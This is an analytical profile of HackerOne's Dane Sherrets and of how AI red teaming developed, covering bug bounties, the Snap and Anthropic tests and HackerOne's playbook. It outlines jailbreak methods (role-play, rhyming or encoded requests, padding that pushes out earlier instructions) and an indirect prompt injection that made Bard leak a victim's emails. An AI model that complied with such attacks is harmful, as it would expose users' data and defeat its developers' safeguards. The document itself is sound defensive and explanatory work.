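# Dane Sherrets: career and work on AI red teaming at HackerOne

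## Career before AI work, and the company Sherrets joined

Dane Sherrets works at HackerOne, a company through which businesses and governments pay independent hackers to find security flaws in their systems. Much of his public work concerns AI red teaming, which means trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm so its makers can fix the failures. By late 2023 he had co-written HackerOne's method for red teaming AI with groups of hackers.

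Hardly anyone worked in AI red teaming in 2019, when Ram Shankar Siva Kumar set up an AI red team at Microsoft, according to CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026). People in the field whose careers began earlier therefore came to it from other work. Sherrets worked on election campaigns, then in jobs helping customers with software. His career is of interest mainly as a documented example of how someone entered the profession when there was no established way to do so.

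### How a bug bounty works

In a bug bounty programme, an organisation pays outside hackers for each valid flaw they report. HackerOne runs these programmes for other organisations. In *Serial CEO Marten Mickos Joins HackerOne*, Darrow (2015) called the company a middleman between "good-guy hackers" and companies that want to fix their software.

The client first publishes the scope, which lists the systems hackers may attack, and the rules of engagement, which govern how they may attack them. A hacker who finds a flaw reports it through HackerOne. HackerOne's *Post Submission Guide* sets the conditions for payment. The flaw must be in scope, reproducible and previously unknown. The hacker must have followed the rules of engagement and must keep the flaw confidential until public disclosure is approved.

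HackerOne's *Report States* describes the next step, the review. A new report waits for validation. If the client uses HackerOne's triage service, HackerOne checks the report first and passes it on to the client's team, which reviews it and judges its severity. A report that passes review is marked "triaged", which means that both sides consider the flaw active and the client starts repairing it. In rare cases, the client still decides at this stage that the report duplicates an earlier one.

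*HackerOne Process* describes the client's half of the work. It is part of the public staff handbook of GitLab, which makes tools for software developers. An engineer on rotation validates each report that HackerOne has let through and copies the valid ones into GitLab's own task tracker. The engineer also sets the bounty by calculating a CVSS score, a standard measure of how serious a flaw is. GitLab closes the report after deploying the fix, and may then make the report public.

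Clients typically pay after they have confirmed and resolved the flaw, though the timing varies by programme. A hacker who hears nothing can post a comment asking for news and, after five business days of silence, request mediation. The client still holds most of the power, because under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* its security team decides whether to pay and how much. Some programmes offer only public recognition, and that goes to the first person to report a given flaw, so a hacker can do weeks of good work and get nothing because somebody else filed the same bug a day earlier.

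According to SecurityInformed's *HackerOne*, the company now sells AI agents that do some of the review by removing duplicate reports and flagging urgent ones, and an engineer at one client, Veterans United Home Loans, said they had cut validation from 20 minutes to five. The company also sells a product for finding flaws in code before release. On the online marketplace of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, it lists AI red teaming as a separate service, alongside "challenges", short, time-limited rounds of testing meant for new releases. ITPro's *HackerOne eyes enterprise growth with double C-suite appointment* places the company in the broader category of "threat exposure management".

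Sherrets joined as a solutions architect, a technical and advisory job that involves designing how a client uses a company's product. At HackerOne the product is the hacking programme. Under the published rules, a client chooses which systems to open to attack, what to pay, whether to buy the triage service and whether to keep the programme private. HackerOne's *Our Leadership* does not list Sherrets among the executives. It lists Kara Sprague as chief executive and includes three of the founders, Jobert Abma, Michiel Prins and Alex Rice, who still hold posts.

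### The vocabulary of AI testing

Red teams worked in computer security long before they tested AI. They simulate attacks on a system at its owner's request. HackerOne's *AI Security 101* applies the same idea to AI, with testers simulating real attacks and misuse and probing the system's other components as well as the model.

A jailbreak gets a model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse. Sherrets described several in *HackerOne*, an interview with Enterprise Security Tech before the 2024 US elections. One is to tell the model to play someone or something else, which draws out answers it would not normally give. Another is to ask for the answer in rhyme or as an encoded message, which often gets past filters. A third is to add a lot of text before the request. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so enough padding can push out the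 earlier instructions, and the model then complies with the request at the end.

Prompt injection is text that makes an AI application act against its builders' intentions. A shop's chatbot, for instance, combines a model with the shop's standing instructions and perhaps a connection to its customer records, and an attacker may care only about the records. People use "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" loosely. CSO Online's *How AI red teams find hidden flaws before attackers do* uses "prompt injection" for crafted inputs that make a model ignore its guardrails, which also covers most jailbreaks.

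A red team needs a threat model before it starts testing. This is a statement of what could go wrong with the particular system, who could cause it and which harms matter most. *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work*, by the research firm Forrester, points out that a chatbot, a drug discovery engine and a help desk tool may all run on generative AI but do not share the same risks. A tester who gets the help desk tool to write a rude poem has found a real problem, but it may well not be one that the tool's owner needs to pay for.

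Sherrets also distinguishes AI security from AI safety, which CSO Online treats as the starting point for any red-teaming job. He describes security as "preventing the outside world from harming the AI system" and safety as "protecting the outside world from the AI system". Security testers have the trade's traditional goals of keeping data confidential and accurate and keeping the service running. Safety testers check whether the model will produce harmful content or help someone misuse it. His example of safety work was a job with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to make sure that nobody could use them to get information about making a bioweapon.

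The formula sorts tests by the direction of the harm, which is not always obvious. Gal Nagli of the security firm Wiz told CSO Online that some chatbots had handed over other users' data when his team simply asked for it by account number. This fits the example of a security issue that Sherrets gave in his interview with Enterprise Security Tech, in which an AI reaches information or functions closed to ordinary users. But a literal reader of the formula might call it a safety failure, because the people harmed are outside the system. For the formula to work, "the AI system" has to include the data and tools connected to it. The tester's technique doesn't settle the classification either, since the same role-playing trick might extract a dangerous recipe from one system and a stranger's bank details from another.

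### Political campaigns and civic groups

"I used to work in political campaigns," Sherrets told Enterprise Security Tech while discussing AI in elections. He recalled conferences on political technology where people described campaigns as "data rich and content poor". The campaigns knew in detail what each group of voters wanted in a candidate, but had no way to write separate emails and social media posts for every group.

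In that interview, Sherrets gave a first-hand account of his campaign work in general but named no candidate or employer. The names come from *Dane Sherrets*, an undated page on me.sh, a site that compiles professional profiles, and they lack first-hand confirmation. The page is a weak source because it is promotional ("a remarkable track record") and still lists him in the job he held before HackerOne.

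According to me.sh, Sherrets was an intern for Congressman Steve Southerland and a sales intern at ADP, a payroll company. He was a field organizer on Charlie Crist's campaign for governor and digital director of Neal Simon's campaign for the US Senate. The site also lists him as recruitment manager at Run for America, outreach manager at the Centrist Project, and digital consultant for Unite America, all of which are civic groups.

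The last two are the same organisation. Charles Wheelan founded it as the Centrist Project in 2014, according to Ballotpedia's *Unite America*, and it later took its present name. In 2025 it described itself as funding nonpartisan election reform. The outreach job there cannot have begun before 2014, and the work for Simon was for his 2018 Senate campaign in Maryland. me.sh does not give dates for any of the political jobs or put them in order, except to call the internships early experiences.

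The same page lists a bachelor's degree in history from the University of West Florida and a certificate in full-stack web development from The George Washington University for Sherrets. Full-stack training covers both the part of a website that visitors see and the part that runs on the server. The certificate may have helped him move from campaigns to software, but without a date for it, that is a guess.

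### Quorum, NowSecure and the move to HackerOne

The first software job on the list is technical solutions specialist at Quorum. me.sh places it before NowSecure and describes it only as technical work that helped clients run their operations.

NowSecure, which tests the security of mobile apps, is better documented. In *Criteria for designating critical software*, a submission to the US standards agency NIST, the company claimed twelve years' experience in that and related work, including the forensic examination of apps. me.sh gives Sherrets's title at NowSecure as technical account manager, a job that consists largely of helping existing customers with the product. A better source supports part of this. According to the biography printed with *Chat Cybersecurity*, an article by Sherrets (2023) in the trade outlet Dark Reading, he worked in mobile application security before HackerOne,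 helping organisations use tools to uncover vulnerabilities in their apps. The biography does not name NowSecure, but its description fits the job well. The move to HackerOne therefore looks like a small change, since he would still be helping clients find flaws, but by using people instead of software.

The date of that move is uncertain. Sherrets was at HackerOne by 12 December 2022, less than two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Information Security Buzz's *Articles and Comments By Dane Sherrets* lists a comment from that day on what ChatGPT could do for security, signed "Solutions Architect at HackerOne". This is the earliest dated evidence, and no dated source usefully narrows how early he could have joined. The Dark Reading article of 24 January 2023 called him a senior solutions architect. He had not necessarily been promoted in between, because Enterprise Security Tech still left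 out "senior" in the run-up to the 2024 elections.

The biography describes his work as helping large enterprises and governments get the most out of bug bounties and ethical hacking. It says he also hunts for bugs in his free time, cares about using advances in cryptography to preserve privacy on the internet, and tinkers with smart contracts. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security and DeFi* defines smart contracts as self-executing code that runs at a specific address on the Ethereum blockchain. Qwoted's *Dane Sherrets*, a profile on a service where journalists look for experts to quote, lists the same interests with a later job title.

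Smart contracts are a natural hobby for a bug hunter because many hold money, anyone can read them, and mistakes are hard to correct after deployment. "People can see every interaction that takes place in a smart contract," Sherrets says in HackerOne's *How Crypto and Blockchain Organizations Manage Complex Attack Surfaces*, adding that the contracts' complexity gives attackers more logic flaws to exploit.

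In a comment that Qwoted reproduces, Sherrets argues that bounties serve a different purpose here than they do for ordinary websites. If a contract holding $100 million in cryptocurrency has a critical flaw, whoever finds it could steal or destroy all of the money. A $1 million bounty may persuade that person to report the flaw and take the smaller sum legally. The bounty therefore competes with theft as well as paying for labour. This is a sensible argument for a finder who is wavering, but a determined thief would still be giving up $99 million, and Sherrets claims only that the bounty "may" work. Typical rewards are also far smaller. HackerOne put the average payout by blockchain organisations at nearly $70,000 in 2024.

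The Dark Reading article was mainly about AI as a tool for security teams. Sherrets argued that AI could speed up their work by helping to write reports, produce code samples and spot trends in large sets of data, but could not replace skilled people. To support this, he compared two vulnerability reports, one by ChatGPT and one by a hacker. ChatGPT's was repetitive, vague and inaccurate, while the hacker's gave full context and detailed advice on how to fix the vulnerability. A single pair of reports is weak evidence, and the result applies only to the version of ChatGPT available that winter. Sherrets's employer also depended on human hackers for its business. He mentioned testing AI systems only once, in passing, when he noted that some organisations had already run bug bounties to find bias in them.

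## How HackerOne came to test AI with groups of hackers in 2023

HackerOne's first AI test, in the summer of 2021, was of a model Twitter used to crop photographs. The model estimated which part of a picture people would look at first and cropped the picture around it. Users complained in October 2020 that the model treated people unequally, and Twitter's own study confirmed this, according to Twitter's *Sharing Learnings From the First Algorithmic Bias Bounty Challenge* (2021). Among other faults, the model favored white faces over Black ones. Twitter then offered cash prizes to outsiders for finding other harms.

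The rules in Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) allowed anyone with a HackerOne account to enter between 30 July and 6 August. Entrants received the model's code and wrote their own assessments of its harms, and a panel of four judges helped review the entries. Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021) put the prize money at $7,000. The Next Web's *Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021) reported that the winners found the model also disadvantaged elderly people, disabled people and Arabic text. Twitter's judges had to compare and rank different harms, whereas the client in an ordinary bug bounty can check a flaw by repeating the attack, and then pays for it.

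The idea for the contest came from Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021). Twitter thanked HackerOne for support in "facilitating" it. Rice, Sherrets and Prins later claimed more credit for HackerOne, writing in *An Emerging Playbook for AI Red Teaming With HackerOne* that the company "organized" the contest with Twitter and that the results helped make the algorithms fairer. Twitter had already begun showing photos uncropped in May 2021, before the contest opened, so the entries cannot explain that change. None of the 2021 accounts mentions Sherrets.

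### The 2023 service and the executive order

The next AI test that HackerOne described came two years later. In August 2023, leading AI companies opened their language models to a public red-teaming event at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. Mislove (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, called it the first of its kind. After the conference, Marten Mickos, then HackerOne's chief executive, wrote in the company's statement *Maintaining the Intelligence Edge in Cybersecurity* that HackerOne was testing whether a text-to-image tool would produce unacceptable pictures. He also announced that leading AI companies had become customers that year. On 19 October, HackerOne (2023) said it was offering security tests of language-model applications to all its customers.

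Eleven days later, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which made red teaming a matter of federal policy. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the order told NIST to write rigorous standards for red teaming AI systems before their release. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) criticised the idea, at that level of description, as "strikingly vague". Somebody still had to decide who should do the testing, how long it should last and what would count as a failure.

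Companies that sold testing therefore had a chance to propose their own answers. In February, HackerOne (2024) suggested that NIST put the principles of the HackerOne playbook into its guidance. Had NIST agreed, federal guidance would have resembled a service that HackerOne already sold. The Trump administration has since revoked the order, as an editor's note from April 2025 records above an article by Bowen (2023), *Biden’s “Sweeping” AI Executive Order is Here. Is the Cybersecurity Industry Ready?*

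### Sherrets's first press comments on AI

Sherrets's comments of December 2022 and January 2023 treated AI mainly as a tool for security work. Qwoted lists further press items without dates. One has the same opening sentence, with the same missing word, as a syndicated copy of Fox Business' *AI fueling rise in cyberattacks*. That article describes a report by the security firm Check Point as released "in recent days", and Check Point Research's *2023 Mid-Year Cyber Security Report* (2023) came out on 23 August. The interview with Sherrets therefore dates from late August or shortly afterwards.

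Sherrets spoke to Fox Business mostly about attackers, who he thought could now write code and personalised scam emails much faster. He also said he had fooled AI companies' systems into giving him information that a hacker should not get. This is the earliest datable sign of Sherrets testing AI models himself, but the article does not connect it with a HackerOne client. He connected such testing to his job in an interview with Enterprise Security Tech before the 2024 elections, where he cited "my experience with AI safety red team testing".

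### The playbook

The playbook is an undated blog post by Rice, Prins and Sherrets. They probably published it in the last weeks of 2023, since they call the executive order recent and HackerOne was citing a playbook to NIST by February 2024. The co-founders Rice and Prins ran technology and product management, while Sherrets advised clients. The three do not say who wrote what, but both remarks that Sherrets signs concern threat models. Threat modelling was probably close to his daily work, since HackerOne's current product guide, *H1 AI Red Teaming*, assigns a solutions architect to guide it in every engagement.

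The paper adapts the bug bounty to AI safety testing. The biggest change is in what counts as a flaw. People largely agree on this in ordinary security work, where a stranger being able to read a customer's records is clearly a flaw, but there is no such agreement about what an AI system should refuse to produce. Sherrets gives the example of an image generator on a social network, which has a different threat model from a chatbot used in medicine. A detailed picture of a wound might be useful to a nurse but unacceptable in a teenager's messaging app.

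HackerOne and the client therefore agree on a threat model before testing starts. Sherrets says they consider factors including the use case, applicable regulations and the system's architecture. The testers also learn what the system is for, where it runs and which protections it already has. This goes beyond the scope and rules of engagement of a bug bounty. The extra preparation makes it possible to judge findings consistently, but testers who are paid to look for listed harms have less reason to look for ones nobody thought of.

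The playbook also changes who takes part. A public bug bounty is open to anyone, and the hackers mostly compete. For AI tests, HackerOne picks 15 to 25 people with different backgrounds and skills, including some who know how language models respond to prompts. Rice and colleagues want them to collaborate more than security testers normally do. The team size is meant to bring in varied perspectives from around the world, which makes sense because an image may be harmless in one country and offensive in another. Rice and colleagues give no results from smaller or larger teams, though, so the range rests on the company's experience, which readers can't check from the post.

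The payment is also different, with testers getting a fixed fee for taking part plus rewards for achieving particular results. Rice and colleagues say this mix has worked best but don't explain why. One likely reason is that a bounty alone gives testers no incentive to share a promising idea with a rival and pays nothing for a week of failed attacks, even though the client learns from them. Another is that a fee alone would pay testers the same whether or not they worked hard.

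Bug bounties often run indefinitely, but the playbook recommends AI tests of 15 to 60 days. Its stated reason is that AI technology changes quickly, so a test should examine specific aspects of safety within a limited period. This is only partly convincing, because a system that keeps changing also needs testing again after each change. The playbook reports that a handful of clients chose continuous testing. HackerOne's later sales brief offers tests of 15 or 30 days.

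Most of these tests are private because the findings are sensitive. The Twitter contest is cited as an example of a public one that worked. Bug bounties can also be private, so the tests differ from them here more in their usual setting than in their method.

The last change has little precedent in bug bounties, where the rules mainly protect the client's systems. Someone testing an image generator may spend days looking at violent or sexual pictures, which can be upsetting in a way that finding a hole in a login page is not. The playbook limits this work to adults who have explicitly agreed to it, and calls for regular mental health support and breaks between assessments.

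### Eighteen testers in two weeks

In the playbook, Rice and colleagues give figures from one engagement without naming the client. A team of 18 made 26 valid findings in the first 24 hours and more than 100 over two weeks. One task was to get past protections against generating images of swastikas, and a tester did so quickly.

The team averaged about one and a half accepted findings per person on the first day, which is good evidence of speed and gave the client problems to work on almost at once. The pace then fell, to about six findings a day over the remaining 13 days if the final total was close to 100. The easy problems may have run out, or the client may have closed off some targets during the test, so the slowdown does not show that the system was nearly safe.

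The figures also don't show how serious the problems were. A hundred mildly rude pictures that passed review would produce the same total as a hundred dangerous ones. Technology Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* describes rigorous testing as including a way to distinguish levels of harm and enough scale to tell systemic weaknesses from isolated ones. HackerOne did not report severity. It also did not report the number of attempts, so readers cannot work out how often the system failed. Outsiders could not fill the gap because, as Sherrets told Enterprise Security Tech, the company had yet to fully disclose any vulnerabilities it had found with its clients.

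There was also no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the client's own staff or an automated tool would have found as much in the same time. Rice and colleagues write that the model is "now far more resilient" against the swastika attack, but they report no retest. A useful retest would repeat the successful attacks on the repaired model and then try new ones.

HackerOne also had a commercial interest in these numbers. It chose which engagement to describe, and the post ends by inviting readers to buy the service. The numbers could still be accurate, but readers have good reason to want the missing ones.

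On 27 February, HackerOne (2024) reported that more than 200 hackers had submitted over 1,200 AI vulnerabilities "since January 2024" and earned over $230,000 in bounties. Those totals would be remarkable for eight weeks. SecurityInformed's copy of the release, *HackerOne leads AI-driven innovation*, gives the start date as January 2023, which is far more plausible. The average bounty was roughly $190, which suggests that many findings were small or that fixed fees made up much of the testers' pay.

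### Snap's image tools

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, hired HackerOne to test its first text-to-image product before launch. Snap was already a longtime bug bounty client, and HackerOne now describes the relationship as spanning over ten years and $1 million in bounties. The test took place before the end of February 2024, by which time HackerOne had quoted Ilana Arbisser, Snap's technical lead for AI safety, about it. It may be the text-to-image test that Mickos mentioned in 2023.

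According to HackerOne, a security expert at Snap suggested something like a bug bounty. Arbisser's team then turned the idea into a "capture the flag" exercise, a common format in which hackers compete to reach set targets. Each flag was a written description of an image that would break Snap's rules, and each had its own bounty. The flags came from eight categories of harm, including violence, sex, self-harm and eating disorders. When someone produced a matching image, Snap removed that flag so that testers would move on to others. Snap and HackerOne changed the bounties during the test to keep testers interested.

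This design partly solved the problem of defining harm, but judging submissions was still difficult. Sherrets described a case in which five people submitted five different images for one flag. Snap paid the bounty for the most realistic image and gave bonuses for other material that it fed back to its model. Sherrets also explained that reviewers could not verify an attack by repeating it, as they would in a normal bug bounty, because a generative model gives a different answer each time. One forbidden image proves that the model can produce it, but measuring how often it does so takes many attempts.

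HackerOne vetted the 21 testers, excluded anyone under 18 and asked candidates how comfortable they were with offensive material. Its platform blurred explicit images until the tester chose to see them. The testers did not need experience with AI, and Arbisser was surprised how many got past the filters despite knowing little about it. Their prompts went into a dataset that Snap uses for safety testing.

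The first exercise had more than 100 flags. The second had ten, with higher prices, and only four of the 21 testers captured any. Snap had deliberately chosen harder targets for the second exercise, so the two results are not comparable and don't prove that Snap had improved its filters. A fair comparison would have used some of the same flags in both exercises.

HackerOne's descriptions of the test have also expanded over time. HackerOne's *AI Safety vs. AI Security* uses Snap as its example of safety testing and Google as its example of security testing. In *AI Security vs. AI Safety*, Sprague says the Snap testers also looked for ways to reach system data. The detailed account, which is the better source for what happened, describes only a search for harmful images.

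Sherrets is documented as an informed commentator on the exercise. He explains the judging and says that Snap helped HackerOne refine its playbook and work out how to price such tests. HackerOne does not say that he designed or managed the exercise.

### Anthropic's public challenge

In its tests with HackerOne, Anthropic defined success much more narrowly, as finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to a whole list of forbidden questions. The tests targeted a defence called Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check what users send to a Claude model and what it sends back. Anthropic writes down which content is allowed and which is not, uses Claude to generate many examples of both, and trains the filters on them.

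Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two rounds of human testing. The first was a bug bounty that HackerOne supported, in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak covering ten questions, and nobody found one, but the prototype was impractical because it refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

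Anthropic opened an improved version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions and spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did over the next two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline case, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

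Anthropic reports 339 participants, and its chart shows the same number passing the first question, so the count probably leaves out people who tried that question and failed. About 1 in 85 of those counted finished.

The challenge showed that the defence could be beaten, but with difficulty. Some conditions favoured the attackers. They could learn from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real criminal would have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also did not repair the filters during the week. The grader made mistakes, although Anthropic calculated that rerunning it would have changed only 0.26% of its results.

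The definition of success favoured Anthropic. Willison (2025) wrote of the first round that a jailbreak which worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. His criticism of the headline result is fair, since someone who wants to do harm may need only one good answer. It applies less to the public round, where Anthropic published how many people passed each level.

Anthropic also tested Claude with and without the filters, a comparison the 18-tester engagement lacked. Across 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, the success rate fell from 86% without the filters to 4.4% with them. The improved filters increased the computing required by 23.7%. This comparison measures the defence's effect far better than a count of findings does, but the prompts were fixed in advance, whereas the people in the challenge could learn from each failure and try again.

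The public challenge was organised very differently from the playbook. It was open to all, lasted a week and drew hundreds of people. It paid no fixed fee, so only the four winners earned anything. The prize money averaged about $15 an hour across all the hours worked. Like the playbook, though, it had a threat model and a definition of success that the client had settled in advance.

HackerOne's part was also smaller than in the Snap test. Anthropic built the demonstration and its grader, judged the jailbreaks and paid the prizes, while HackerOne hosted the reward rules. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* presents the event as a partnership and as evidence of what outside researchers can contribute. HackerOne's sales brief also gives the participation figures, but not how many people succeeded. HackerOne is also Anthropic's customer, since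 its AI assistant runs on Claude, according to Anthropic's *HackerOne’s Hai accelerates vulnerability validation by 75% with Claude*.

Sherrets has used HackerOne's work with Anthropic as his example of safety testing, but neither company mentions a role for him in its account of the challenge. He appears only in HackerOne's account, where he comments generally on why outside researchers complement internal teams. Anthropic then began another programme with HackerOne and offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated system it had not yet released, as it describes in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

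## Job titles, research and talks since 2024

While HackerOne was building up its AI tests, Sherrets went from solutions architect in December 2022 to senior solutions architect by January 2023 and staff innovations architect by June 2025. Technology companies commonly use "staff" for a specialist rank above "senior" that need not involve managing anyone. CSO Online gives his latest title with "of emerging technologies" at the end.

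### When the title changed

The earliest dated use of the new title is in Techstrong TV's *Evaluating AI Platform Security* (2025), an 11 June video interview in which Sherrets discussed a HackerOne report on how much security various AI platforms provide. Less than six months earlier, *The vital role of red teaming in safeguarding AI systems and data* (Sherrets, 2024), an article for the trade site InfoWorld, still gave Sherrets's title as just "solutions architect". The title therefore probably changed in the first half of 2025.

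The InfoWorld byline is unreliable, though, because it omits "senior" almost two years after Dark Reading used it. Dark Reading's author profile and his profile on Hospitality Net, a hotel industry site, both give the senior title. The Hospitality Net profile is undated, but its photograph is timestamped 14 December 2023. Nothing suggests he was demoted in between, so InfoWorld most likely shortened the title, as Enterprise Security Tech did.

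HackerOne's blog doesn't reliably show the order in which Sherrets held these job titles, because it prints an author's current title on old posts. In *Recap*, Sherrets summarized a live question session in which one speaker mentioned, as recent news, a chatbot that had agreed to sell someone a car. That happened at a Chevrolet dealership in December 2023, so the session probably took place in early 2024, but the post calls Sherrets a staff innovations architect.

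His HackerOne author page still showed that title in August 2026, and there is no sign in the news up to December 2026 that he has changed role or employer. The page is weak evidence by itself, since companies often leave a former employee's posts online.

Sherrets's published job description has changed less than his title. Newer profiles replace "ethical hacking services" with "AI red teaming services" and leave the rest of the sentence almost unchanged. He was already describing his experience of AI safety tests before the 2024 elections, so the new title may have recognised work he had taken on earlier. HackerOne's guide *Securing the Future of AI*, which cites material from February 2025, also calls him an "AI security researcher".

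### The DEF CON talk

Sherrets and Shlomie Liberow, a colleague at HackerOne, were scheduled to speak at DEF CON 33 in Las Vegas on 8 August 2025. Their talk, "Securing Intelligence", was about how hackers break AI systems and how bug bounty programmes can keep up. Bug Bounty Village (2025), which ran this part of the conference, listed the talk on a creator stage. It later counted more than 3,600 attendees and over 60 speakers across the weekend.

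HackerOne (2025) sponsored the village and promised to highlight AI testing there, so the invitation is not much of an independent endorsement. Interest in AI testing did extend beyond HackerOne, as the same programme included Jason Haddix's session "Attacking AI" and a panel on jailbreaking.

According to Conference Intel's *Designing and Participating in AI Bug Bounty Programs*, a machine-written summary, the talk would teach hackers techniques for finding flaws in AI systems and programme managers how to structure a bounty programme to deal with those flaws. Conference Intel is a weak source because it puts the talk on the main stage, which contradicts the organisers' schedule, and misspells both speakers' names in a second entry, *How Hackers Are Breaking Modern AI Systems*. The three examples come from that second entry.

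One example involved Virtuals, a crypto project built around AI agents, and a "credential chain", the term used in the summary. Credentials are the passwords and access keys that let people or programs into a system. In a chain, an attacker uses one exposed credential to get into a system and finds the next credential there. The attacker doesn't need to trick a model, so an agent that follows its instructions perfectly can still be unsafe if a stranger has the keys to the system it runs on.

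Another was a US Defense Department contest to find bias in language models. It ran from 29 January to 27 February 2024 and started with open-source chatbots, according to CDO Magazine's *DoD AI Office Launches Bounty Program to Detect LLM Bias* (2024). Members of the public could enter without much coding background. Twitter had already held an AI bias bounty in 2021, although securingdev's blog post *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias* called the Defense Department's contest the first.

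The department's partners for the contest were ConductorAI-Bugcrowd and BiasBounty.AI, according to HSToday. Bugcrowd is a rival of HackerOne, so this was not a HackerOne project, and if Sherrets or Liberow took part, they presumably entered in their own time. Finding bias differs a good deal from following a chain of keys, because one unfair reply may be chance and a convincing report has to show a pattern over many replies.

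The last example was a demonstration of indirect prompt injection connected with Gray Swan, an AI security company, which the summary misnames "Grace Swan". In an indirect attack, the attacker plants harmful text in something the AI will read later, such as an email or a shared document, rather than typing it into the chat as in a direct attack. The victim may never see the text.

HackerOne's guide describes an attack on Google's chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, after Google connected it to users' Gmail, Drive and Docs. Within 24 hours of that launch, Joseph Thacker and two other researchers showed that planted text could make Bard leak a victim's emails. Google paid them $20,000. The attack depended on Bard having access to private mail, which could be stolen, and also reading material from strangers, where instructions could be planted.

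It is unclear which of the three pieces of work was Sherrets's, because Conference Intel credits the two speakers jointly with finding bugs in AI systems, in their jobs and as a hobby. The Virtuals case would suit someone who tinkers with smart contracts, but that is only circumstantial evidence that it was his.

There is better evidence that Sherrets tests AI systems himself, starting with his remarks to Fox Business in 2023. In HackerOne's *AI Security 101*, he writes that on the CISO Series, a security show, he had recently gone through a prompt injection that opened a backdoor, a hidden way into a system. He does not say there whether he found the flaw or was explaining someone else's.

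### Advice to programme managers

The question-and-answer session contains Sherrets's most specific advice for companies that want hackers to test their AI. He appeared with Thacker, who hacks as rez0, and Katie Paxton-Fear, known as InsiderPhD. His write-up covers eleven questions, but he attributes only one answer to himself, so most of the information comes from the other two.

Sherrets answered a question about how to test AI tools through a HackerOne bounty programme. He recommended adding the model to the scope under HackerOne's "AI model" category, which he said would attract more hackers interested in AI. He also advised the client to describe the exact threat scenario on its policy page and state which data the model can access.

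Suppose a bank puts an AI assistant on its website but lists only the website in the scope. Hackers can't tell whether the bank would pay for a rude reply, bad advice about fees or a leaked balance. If the bank explains on its policy page that the assistant can read account records, and that it worries most about one customer seeing another's, hackers know where to focus. Any client can write this few-line version of the playbook's threat model.

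Many companies build their products on a model from a supplier such as OpenAI. Paxton-Fear added that a client that does this must first state whether it or the supplier is responsible for a bad answer. Otherwise, a hacker can report a real problem and both companies can reject it. She thought companies passed too much of this responsibility on to third parties.

Thacker advised companies to set flags, as Snap did, and to explain to the hackers how the system's protections work. He thought hackers who knew the design could show the client its worst case sooner, because few tools yet existed for getting round defences against prompt injection. He also wanted companies to pay for traditional flaws introduced with an AI feature. The Virtuals example supports this, because a programme that paid only for tricking the model would have offered nothing for the exposed keys.

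Thacker also warned that ordinary bounty hunters don't think about safety by default, so a client running a safety test must define very clearly what it wants. In his InfoWorld article, Sherrets instead told companies to use researchers skilled in AI and in manipulating prompts. Snap's inexperienced testers succeeded when they had a description of each target to work from, which gives some support to Thacker's emphasis. Clear targets may make up for a lack of expertise when testing an image generator, but they would probably help less with a system of linked agents, where the tester first has to work out what is connected to what.

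### The InfoWorld article

In the InfoWorld article, Sherrets argued for AI red teaming to business readers, starting with regulation. Governments were debating how to control AI, he wrote, but regulating something well requires understanding it, and "we don't know what we don't know about AI". He argued that companies should therefore adopt a flexible, repeatable way of finding and fixing risks, such as NIST's frameworks, and that what they learned could then help shape later policy.

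Sherrets then discussed outside researchers, who bring a fresh and independent view. He wanted them to work closely with the client's staff, and he wanted clients to think harder about instructions and incentives, because what counts as harmful for a bank may matter less for a social media chatbot. He suggested rewards for each security flaw and each "potential abuse" scenario. This version leaves out the playbook's fixed fee for taking part.

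The first half of the argument is sound, and the bank example is brief and useful. The case for hiring outside hackers is weaker, because Sherrets called red teaming effective and efficient but gave no figures or named case, even though HackerOne had already worked with Snap by then. InfoWorld ran the article in a series open to vendors, with a notice that it does not accept marketing material, but Sherrets still recommends a service that HackerOne sells. The article also doesn't compare outside testers with a company's own staff at the same cost, which a sceptical reader would want to see.

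Its appeal to official policy also quickly became outdated. Sherrets presented red teaming as in line with the US government's vision for AI three weeks before the Trump administration revoked Biden's executive order. The practical advice was less affected because the NIST framework outlasted the order.

### The introductory guide

*AI Security 101* is the most practical of these pieces for a newcomer. Sherrets opens it with a survey from April and May 2025 of 400 chief information security officers, so the piece dates from that spring at the earliest. In the survey, 84% of them were responsible for overseeing how their organisations deployed AI. The smallest size band it describes starts at 1,000 employees, so the figure can't be applied to small firms.

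Sherrets divides a test into six stages. The team chooses the systems and objectives, then works out what could go wrong, whether by accident or through malice. It writes realistic test cases, including some in which an ordinary user runs into a problem by accident. It then runs the attacks and reports the results in order of priority, with their likely effect on the business. In the last stage, which is missing from the playbook's account of the swastika attack, the client repairs the system and the team repeats the tests.

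The guide also covers AI agents with too much access, a danger that the playbook's image generators did not present. An agent is a model that can act through other software, for instance by reading files or sending messages. Anyone who takes control of it through prompt injection gains whatever access it has. Removing permissions the agent does not need limits the damage even when an injection succeeds, so excess access is one of the more useful things a test can uncover.

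Sherrets's distinction between AI red teaming and traditional red teaming is less convincing. He writes that traditional testing secures systems while AI red teaming secures the intelligence inside them. But he lists ordinary application flaws under both, and his definition of AI red teaming includes probing the whole system. The Virtuals case would be hard to classify as only one or the other.

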